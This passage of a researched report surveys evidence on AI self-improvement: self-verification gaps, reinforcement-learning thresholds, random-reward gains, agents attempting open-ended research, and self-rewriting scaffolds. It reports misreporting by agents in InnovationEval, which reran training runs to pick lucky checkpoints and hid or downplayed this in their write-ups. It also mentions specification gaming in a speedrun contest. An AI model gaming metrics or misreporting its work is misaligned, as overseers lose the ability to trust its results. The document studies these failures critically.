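Song and colleagues tested openly available base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families on mathematics problems. The smallest models, including the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2, solved a fair number of problems, but their gap was zero or negative under nearly every rating method. Under some methods, the relative gap then rose steadily with pretraining compute. They conjecture that it rises by a fixed amount each time this compute doubles, and that the amount differs between model families.

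On these problems, the relative gap seemed to grow gradually. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and whether the smallest models failed depended on how they rated their answers. The half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 gained 3.4 points when it labelled its answers correct or incorrect, with a well-chosen cut-off. That was more than the 72-billion version's 2.4 points. The small model gained less than one point when it had to reason in writing before giving a verdict.

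The results on small Sudoku puzzles fit the threshold view much better. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest benefited from checking its own work, even though checking a finished grid is easier than filling one in.

| Qwen-2 model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | −0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

Someone who had only the first three models' results would have seen no self-improvement and no hint that it was coming. But the largest model's kept answers were almost three times as accurate as its answers overall. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen examples of checking mathematics in training, but not of checking Sudoku, so a model had to work out how to do it. The table can't show how sudden the change was, because it skips from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters and the gap could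 have grown gradually in between.

On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, regardless of size, presumably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either.

Larger models did not keep improving for longer either. When Song and colleagues repeated the process with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models failed to recognise rare correct answers. This result matches the forum post's guess, made with 65% confidence, that repeated training on a model's own outputs would bring diminishing returns. These models were above the threshold for a positive gain per round but clearly below the threshold for sustained growth.

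### Models of the same size

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave the same training to Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have about three billion parameters. The models learned to play Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They were trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a puzzle, a program checks the answer, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%, a difference that was not caused by size.

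Before this training, Qwen already often checked its intermediate results and backtracked when an approach failed, while Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion parameters, showed more of these behaviours but still seldom backtracked.

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by first training Llama briefly on worked examples that contained them. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen under the same reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the habits. Examples of the same length that contained only filler text left Llama at about 30 to 35%. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens (small chunks of text) of mathematical writing rich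 in these habits also brought Llama level with Qwen, while a matching set with few of the habits did not.

Llama lacked certain habits rather than ability, and a small amount of text supplied them. Stronger models helped produce that text, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the worked examples, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen selected and rewrote the mathematical texts. Llama therefore crossed the threshold with help, and we can't tell from this experiment whether it could have found these habits alone.

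*Absolute Zero* (2025) also compares models of one size, in a set-up that comes closer to self-improvement without outside help. A single model invents small programming tasks and then tries to solve them, and the computer runs the code to check the answers. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the reward for inventing the task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

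The model gets the most reward for inventing tasks it can solve only occasionally, and none for tasks that are trivial or out of reach. This creates its own capability threshold, because a model that can't invent tasks at the edge of its ability gets no useful training signal.

Two versions of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters went through this training. The general version gained about 3.2 points on average across three coding benchmarks, and the version with extra pretraining on code gained 5.0. The code version also gained 15.2 points in mathematics, from 23.9 to 39.1, although the tasks it made for itself were all about programs. It had started below the general version, which averaged 27.5 in mathematics. As with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a model's starting score on a subject was a poor predictor of how much it would gain.

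### Gains from random rewards

Some gains from training have little to do with the feedback. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models rewards that had no connection to whether their answers were correct. According to the abstract, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, still rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. An experimenter who used only correct rewards might have credited all 29.1 points to learning from feedback.

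The effect did not carry over to other model families. In the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Llama and OLMo2 (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on a mathematics competition from 2025. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated the contrast between Qwen and Llama. It also found only marginal gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version of the same Qwen model with further training, so a result may not carry over even within a family.

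One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards leads the model to retrieve answers it has memorised. Shao and colleagues argue instead that their training algorithm favours what the model already tended to do, because it limits how far each update can go. For Qwen, that included reasoning in code.

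Neither explanation covers all the evidence. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) offers a model of how random rewards could help even when the training data did not contain the test. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards improved Llama's performance on two kinds of task, although Llama almost never reasoned in code before or after training. The fit between a model and a task seems to matter more than the model's family. If an outsider finds that a self-training method works on Qwen, a sensible first check is to try it on a model with different training data, using a test written after both models were trained.

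### One model at successive stages of training

One weakness of all these comparisons is that the two models differ in many ways at once. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by using checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in its training. Most of their tests used the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2, so the network's size and design stayed the same. They trained each checkpoint with reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems, once with correct rewards and once with random ones.

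| Stage of training | Mean gain, correct rewards (points) | Mean gain, random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |

Early in training, the model could not benefit from feedback. By the end of pretraining, it improved greatly when trained with correct rewards, even though it had solved only 2.5% of the problems before that extra training. In another comparison, two checkpoints each solved 3.5% before the extra training, but the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. This is the strongest support among these experiments for the claim that failure at one stage is weak evidence of failure at a later one.

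After pretraining, OLMo-2's developers switched to a selected mixture of higher-quality and task-focused texts. Once the model had trained on five billion tokens of this mixture, about 0.13% of the amount it had already seen, the mean gain from random rewards jumped to 26.8 points. The kind of data evidently mattered more here than the amount. The problems were new, so the model could not simply have remembered the answers.

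Mao and colleagues also trained the checkpoints from just before and just after this switch on identical sets of answers with identical random rewards. When both trained on answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and its best run reached 80%. The earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and its best run reached 9.5%. The later checkpoint was better at learning from the same answers, and also better at producing answers to train on.

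The boundary was not clean. Four of the eight runs accounted for most of the 26.8-point gain, so an experimenter who ran the test once could easily have missed it. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. A model that had permanently crossed a threshold would not vary like this. SmolLM2, a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters, benefited from correct rewards but only weakly from random ones at every checkpoint tested.

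### From small models to frontier research

Training compute predicts self-improvement fairly well among models with similar data, as in the work of Song and colleagues, but much less well when the data differ. Llama improved on Countdown after training on 8.3 million tokens of suitable text, and OLMo-2 responded differently after a 0.13% increase in training. A developer that compares successive versions of its own model is therefore better placed to extrapolate than an outsider who reasons from Qwen or Llama to Claude, whose training data are secret.

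The threshold also depends on the task. After 462 billion tokens of pretraining, training with correct rewards brought OLMo-2 to 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. If two tasks this simple have such different thresholds in the same model, there is no reason to expect a single threshold for research as a whole. Knowing the threshold for Sudoku or Countdown doesn't help locate the thresholds for writing training code or choosing experiments.

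All the models in these experiments are far weaker than the ones frontier laboratories used in 2026. The largest open ones had about 70 billion parameters, and even the 2026 study by Mao and colleagues used small models. Frontier models have almost certainly passed every threshold described here, since they have already had extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Recursive self-improvement depends on whether their gains persist from one round to the next when the work is research. In the one experiment here that followed self-training over several rounds, the gains soon ran out.

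These results also complicate Christiano's expectation that weaker versions will come first and be visible. Weaker versions do usually come first. GPT-3.5 occasionally improved its scaffold before GPT-4 did so reliably, and OLMo-2 learned from correct rewards long before it learned from random ones. But people saw these intermediate stages only because they could run the same experiment on the weaker models. A laboratory could move an unreleased model past these stages with a modest change in its training data, and outsiders would see only a model that didn't respond to a method and then one that did.

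## The case that success on checkable tasks does not show research ability

Frontier models learn readily from an answer key or from a program that returns a score. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI agents have made progress in AI research mainly where such a check exists. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, they accept that agents can speed up narrow work, such as making AI systems more efficient, but don't think this will lead to broad recursive self-improvement. If they are right, steadily rising scores on checkable tasks are weak evidence of when agents will be able to do research.

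The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected a gap like this, since they considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most of them also thought that an AI able to solve the engineering tests of the time would speed up AI research significantly. One can therefore accept that engineering ability differs from research ability and still expect much faster progress.

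### Checkable and open-ended work

A task is checkable if people choose a measure of success before the agent starts and a program can apply that measure. The agent can then work by hill-climbing, which means making a change and keeping it if the score improves. For example, Prime Intellect, an AI company, has asked agents to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of prediction error in as few training steps as possible. The agents start with a working script that needs 3,290 steps and the information that a better method exists.

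A researcher with an open question often doesn't know whether a better method exists or how to score an attempt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list parts of research that they think agents can't reach by hill-climbing, including choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and recognising when an approach has failed and it is time to start over.

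Some developers have tested open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to blind peer review, but peer review gives inconsistent results. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If each paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. METR (2026) sees the same bias towards successes in reports of what AI has contributed to AI research.

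### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could not have learned the findings in training or looked them up online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

The first paper was about whether one can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the network's parameters. The second was about how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data differ from the old in a way that makes the model less accurate, and it should use something special about this type of model. The questions contained no hints about a promising approach.

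The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, at its extra-high reasoning setting, in general-purpose open-source agent software. Each had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, separate credit for experiments on graphics processors (GPUs), and full web access. Each could also hand work to subagents, one of which saw only the finished paper and reviewed it like a conference referee. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the researchers granted because the agents had submitted drafts they had rated "Weak Reject" in their own reviews, along with plans for using more time. The researchers also worked around a software bug and asked for more readable rewrites.

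| Grade from the original authors | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators wrongly predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

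The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and both graders said they resembled their own early ideas. But the agents discarded them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that no such alarm could exist and reported this as its result. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, objected that a few failed attempts can't support such a general conclusion.

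AI reviewers found many of the faults the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over with a new approach. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, it replaced it with a less interesting one.

The agents' own review never accepted a draft, and the drafts were bad. A good verifier would have produced this record, but so would a reviewer that rejects everything, so the record doesn't show that the agents lacked only good proposals. In the earlier formula for expected gain, such a reviewer never accepts a bad change ($f = 0$), but it never accepts a good one either ($t = 0$), so it can't produce any improvement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which kind of reviewer they had.

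The agents also managed their resources badly. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they spent only $1,130 and $1,235. One declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Both ignored the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS could have rejected their papers without review.

To check whether the failures were specific to one model and its software, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's agent software. Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent most of the $3,000 on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing, and the money ran out in just over two days. Sol did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the Opus agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts.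 But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

### What two papers can support

Two rejections are weak statistical evidence. Before the experiment, the median guess among twelve collaborators was that an agent had a 30% chance of at least a weak accept. If that was right, and the two attempts were independent, both would fail about half the time:

$$(1 - 0.3)^2 = 0.49$$

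Even an agent that succeeded 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The grades are more informative than the number of failures, because neither paper came close to acceptance and similar faults appeared in the logs of every run.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers, which had not written competing papers, made many of the same criticisms, so bias probably doesn't fully explain the low grades. The comparison was also demanding, because the human authors had taken months and used far more GPU time, and the agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing.

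Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence soon. They invited collaborators with other views and released the reviews and the logs for the paper that has since become public. The co-authors still disagree about why the agents failed. Some see a lack of creativity, others poor judgement or "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent can't abandon an early conclusion. The cause matters for predicting how the next model will perform. Running a second agent that doesn't know the first one's conclusions might overcome lock-in, but it would not help if the agents lack ideas.

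They also don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If laboratories improve their models mostly by hill-climbing on well-specified goals, agents could speed up the work a great deal without writing an acceptable NeurIPS paper. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the parts agents can't do would then limit the overall pace.

### Rediscovering a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a larger test by Epoch AI, called InnovationEval. The agents had to invent a new method for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. Claude Fable 5 (a stronger Anthropic model than Opus 4.8) and GPT-5.6 Sol each started from a strong existing method and had to improve on it, with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO),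 a method from a recent human-written paper. SDPO has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and its improvement counted as 100%.

Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Newer models released while Epoch AI was finishing the work probably had, so their runs tested something closer to memory and execution.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, 15% after corrections |
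| Claude Fable 5 | None | No real improvement |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Had the paper's text | Short of SDPO's score |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably memorised | Highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but still short of it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably memorised | Tried SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and fell short |

Sol's 35% fell to 15% because its method slowed training considerably and Epoch AI counted only the gain from legitimate changes. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's score is in doubt for a different reason, because Anthropic deliberately limits what that model does in frontier AI research.

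The agents' write-ups were misleading. Both models reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its reruns. Both models also described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the mechanisms came from.

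Reruns can make a useless method look good. Suppose a method changes nothing, and its score varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of $n$ runs will on average exceed the true score by

$$\text{bias} \approx 0.56\,\sigma \ (n=2), \qquad 1.16\,\sigma \ (n=5), \qquad 1.54\,\sigma \ (n=10)$$

If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a worthless method would show an apparent gain of about a point and a half.

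In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this sort. Their agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Both studies included Sol, which preregistered its hypotheses on the TabPFN question and reported a negative result. The difference may come from the tasks, since InnovationEval used a score that luck could raise, while the shadow evaluations required a paper that would satisfy a reviewer.

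A checkable task can still require some of the judgement that Kapoor and Narayanan consider missing. In InnovationEval, a program could score every attempt, and the agents still failed. Each attempt took a lot of compute. If one training run took 30 GPU-hours (an invented figure), the whole compute budget would allow 100 runs, compared with more than five million two-second runs. With so few attempts, an agent has to judge which ideas are worth testing.

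Knowing about SDPO was not enough for the agents, which suggests that they lacked more than ideas. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is also still a bottleneck.

SDPO was also a demanding standard. Epoch AI chose it after its inventors had shown that it worked, and many of the training methods people try don't work. Nobody knows how often a skilled human team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours would have found something as good.

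### Where agents do beat people

Agents have done much better on tasks where feedback is frequent and easy to get. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post, models had to shorten the training of a small image classifier while keeping its accuracy at 94%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the existing record of 1.98 seconds. In its best run, Fable cut the time to 1.83 seconds. As the title indicates, Fable also led in specification gaming, which means following a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose.

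Results from such contests are sometimes useful elsewhere. METR (2026) looked at the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One contribution, the Muon optimiser, is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2. By April, AI agents had received credit for four later improvements. METR cautions that the agents may have read about relevant ideas in training, so their improvements may not be original.

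Agents have probably come closest to a clear success in open-ended research in an April 2026 project, where Anthropic's agents far outscored people at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The problem was open, but Anthropic had reduced it to a numerical score. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion, and together they had to make either-or judgements, such as which of two chat replies is better or whether a piece of mathematics is correct. Anthropic chose small models so that each training run would take less than two hours.

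The human result was also a modest standard. According to *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*, a summary of the project, people achieved it by tuning known methods, so it doesn't show what they could have invented. The agents tended to converge on a few ideas until people gave each of nine agents a different, loosely worded direction, after which they explored 11 families of methods. People therefore supplied some of the breadth that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

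Even on checkable tasks, agents do not always succeed. *AI4AI-Bench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a benchmark of ten research codebases in which an agent has four hours on a GPU to improve a training algorithm. Agents sometimes improved the algorithm, but not reliably, and the outcome depended heavily on how much reasoning they were allowed.

Agents with more freedom produce careful but unoriginal work. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 agents that worked for 12 weeks, choosing their own hypotheses within broad themes set by people. In blind comparisons with recent human preprints, the agents' studies scored higher on rigour and clarity and lower on novelty and significance. About 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction,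 the agents tended towards small variations on existing benchmarks. At least some of the ratings came from language models that read only the text. Text-only review missed errors in the agents' code, so their advantage in rigour may be smaller than it looks.

### This generation of models, or this kind of work

The failures could be specific to this generation of models, in which case the next generation may not repeat them. But they could also come from a kind of work that training on checkable tasks doesn't teach, and then better scores on those tasks would not help.

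Several of the faults look likely to fade as agents improve. Losing track of a deadline, forgetting an instruction and stopping with most of the budget unspent are problems of managing a long task, and agents have been getting better at long tasks. A later instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Owen and Bye likewise think recent models score far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have.

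Neither view easily explains the breakdown by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, even though a program can test such code quite well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure. If success depended only on how easily the work can be checked, the order should be closer to the reverse. But the tasks may differ in difficulty, and the estimated success rates may be too high where checking is weakest, because a mistake in a written summary is easier to miss than a crash.

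Other evidence suggests that the agents struggle because of the kind of work involved. In trial runs without reasoning, Opus 4.8 wrote worse papers and skimmed the literature, but it made the same basic mistakes in choosing and abandoning ideas as it did with extra-high reasoning. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve the agents' set-up, it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much as the agents had done in their own research.

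OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour with much stronger models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the technology site ixbt.com, reports that they credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of them. But some pretraining researchers had worked out solutions jointly with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed he was still better at telling which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

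Even if this weakness is real, it may not be permanent, because developers can also train for judgement. The Russian business magazine Инк describes Faraday, an agent from the London start-up Inherent. Faraday reads a paper from which Inherent has removed one graph of results, then tries to reconstruct the experiment behind the graph. Its training rewarded it for meeting criteria written for each task, including the quality of its experimental design. Inherent says that Faraday beat GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on the company's own test, although it is built on a much smaller model and leaves the coding to GPT-5.5. The test covers only the reproduction of published work, so it can't show that this training helps with discovery.

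Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would help distinguish between the explanations. If the failures are specific to this generation of models, grades should rise along with scores on checkable tasks, and we should see agents in the logs dropping a failed approach and starting again. If the failures come from the kind of work, newer models will break more speed records while the authors keep giving the agents' papers ones and twos for the same reasons. Ten papers would be far more convincing than two, because an agent with a 30% chance of acceptance on each paper would fail all ten less than 3% of the time.

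The questions must be new each time, because a high score means less if the model has already read the answer. The personality paper is now public, and GPT-6 Astra had probably read the answer when it was tested on InnovationEval. If a newer model came close to matching a method published after its training ended, that would favour the first explanation. If it scored highly only on methods it had read about, that would favour the second.

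If a model succeeded after training like Faraday's, Kapoor and Narayanan would be right that checkable tasks don't teach research judgement, but developers could still close the gap quickly if they had a grader good enough to train against. Kirgis and colleagues could test their AI reviewers as graders by mixing human papers of known quality with the agents' drafts and checking whether the reviewers accept the good human papers.

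## How much of a result belongs to scaffolding and tools

When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, they also switched the agent software to OpenAI's Codex. Sol managed its budget very differently from Claude Opus 4.8, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the software. Most claims about self-improvement have the same problem.

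If a model improves by training on its own outputs, the gain is in that model's parameters, so the developer has to reproduce it in the next model. An agent that improves its scaffold instead produces files that people can run with a new model on the day it comes out, though the files may help the new model more than the old one, less, or not at all. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model.

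### How an agent rewrites its own scaffold

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts Schmidhuber's Gödel machine to language models. Proving that a rewrite will help is practically impossible for a modern AI system, so this system makes the change and then tests it on coding problems. The base model stays the same throughout. The system starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

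The system keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced. In each round it picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. In simplified form, if agent $i$ has score $s_i$ and $n_i$ children, its chance of selection is

$$p_i \propto \frac{s_i}{1+n_i}$$

An agent that solves 40% of the problems and has three children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.3, so the system is three times as likely to pick it.

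The parent then reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature. The system gives this proposal back to the parent as an ordinary programming task, except that the code to change is the parent's own.

The system then tests the edited copy on ten problems and discards it if it can no longer edit code. Otherwise the copy attempts 50 more problems. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the most promising agents go on to 200. A working agent enters the archive even if it scores below its parent. This mattered because the best SWE-bench agent's line of descent included two drops in score.

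The agent, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its base model, raised its SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. It had learned to view files by line and to replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. It also made several attempts at a problem and used a model to choose the best.

On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems used in the search. On the full benchmark it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. Part of the larger gain was probably luck, as with the best of several reruns in InnovationEval. The 50.0% score on SWE-bench also comes from problems that guided the search, so it may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

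Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, so improvements to later agents did not improve the editing. Its scores rose early and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is some evidence of recursion, since improved agents seem to have made better improvements. But the agents could not change the rules for keeping the archive or choosing parents.

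The method assumes that an agent that is better at coding problems is also better at editing itself. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by applying the same editing process to different agents from four pools. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any pool. High scorers have less left to fix, so they may still be the better editors, but a benchmark score is evidently a poor guide to which agent will improve most.

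### The same scaffold with other models

Zhang and colleagues then took the agent that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and replaced the model inside it.

| Model | Original scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |

With the original scaffold, the three models score about the same, with OpenAI's o3-mini slightly ahead. With the evolved scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads o3-mini by more than 26 points. A tester who had only the original scaffold would have missed nearly all of the difference between the models.

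Both replacement models improved with the new scaffold without any further evolution, so at least some of its benefit carries over to other models. But o3-mini gained only a third as much as the model the scaffold evolved with. It may have been less capable of using the new tools, or the scaffold may have suited behavior that the two Claude models share. We can't tell which, because only one of the models tested was from outside the Claude family.

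The gains also carried over unevenly between benchmarks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot did. That agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

The experiment also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet only inside a scaffold that an older model had written. It worked well there, but it had no chance to write its own. Recursive self-improvement depends at least as much on whether stronger models write better scaffolds as on how well they use existing ones.

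### Gains from luck and from extra attempts

A higher score after evolution can have causes that have little to do with a better design. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) (many papers call the scaffold a harness) divides a gain into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{overfitting}} + \Delta_{\text{extra compute}} + \Delta_{\text{remainder}}$$

Overfitting means the scaffold has adapted to the particular problems used in the search. Extra compute means the new scaffold lets the model work longer or make more attempts. The gain that remains after subtracting both is an upper bound on the improvement that generalises. The paper applied this breakdown to 11 models and three evolution methods. In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain on the search problems, overfitting or extra compute explained a large share of the gain.

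Extra attempts alone can raise an agent's score substantially. If an agent has an independent 20% chance of solving each problem on each try, and a perfect judge picks the best of three tries, it will solve $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, of the problems. Real agents gain much less from trying again, because they tend to keep failing on the same problems and real judges make mistakes. Still, an evolved agent that makes several attempts should be compared with the original agent given the same number.

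Wang and colleagues held the model fixed at GPT-5.4 and applied four evolution methods to two scaffolds, on 97 banking tasks and 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Of the 16 resulting agents, 11 had a higher average success rate than the agent they started from, and the changes ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 6.6. Wang and colleagues made eight passes through the tasks. Success rates varied by roughly two to five points between passes, so many of these gains could not be detected in a single pass.

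All 16 agents also could no longer solve some tasks that the original could. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points, even though it could no longer solve ten tasks that its predecessor had solved at least once.

Eight of the 11 improved agents cost more per attempt, but that can still be good value. One evolved agent solved 56.7% of the banking tasks at least once in four passes, more than the original solved in eight, and at a lower total cost.

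These gains are far smaller than the 30 points the Darwin Gödel Machine gained on SWE-bench. GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its starting scaffolds, Codex and a small open-source agent called MiniSWE, were better than Claude's two basic tools. Before any evolution, Codex was only three to four points ahead of MiniSWE. These results would make sense if strong models need less help from scaffolds, but the tasks also differed, so comparing the two studies can't settle whether they do.

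### Less need for help, or better use of it

Scaffolding will probably help less as models improve, because much of it compensates for weaknesses that better models don't have. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that had to produce plans. After the scaffold was evolved, the model delivered a finished plan in 88% of cases, up from 59%, largely because it got stuck in loops less often. On tasks where it delivered a plan both before and after, the quality hardly changed, so a model that never gets stuck would gain little from such a scaffold.

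One can also expect tools to help more as models improve, because stronger models use them better. A weak model may ignore a good search tool or misread its results.

Both effects can operate at once. Let $b$ be the model's success rate with the old scaffold and $u$ the share of its failures that the new scaffold removes, after subtracting any new failures. The gain is then

$$g = (1-b)\,u$$

Better models have fewer failures for a scaffold to remove, but the scaffold may remove a larger share of them. Let $b$ be a model's success rate without the scaffold and $u$ the share of its failures that the scaffold removes. In an invented example, a weak model with $b = 0.1$ and $u = 0.2$ gains 18 points, a middling one with $b = 0.4$ and $u = 0.6$ gains 36, and a strong one with $b = 0.9$ and $u = 0.7$ gains only 7. An experimenter who tested only the weak and middling models would conclude that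 gains grow with capability, while one who tested only the middling and strong models would conclude that they shrink.

Two experiments give enough figures to calculate $u$. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) evolved a scaffold with a weaker Qwen model and then ran it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *TTHE* (2026) evolved a scaffold with a DeepSeek model and then ran it with two other models on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions.

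| Experiment | Model | Old scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) | Gain (points) | Failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* | Qwen | 29.2 | 78.0 | 48.8 | 69 |
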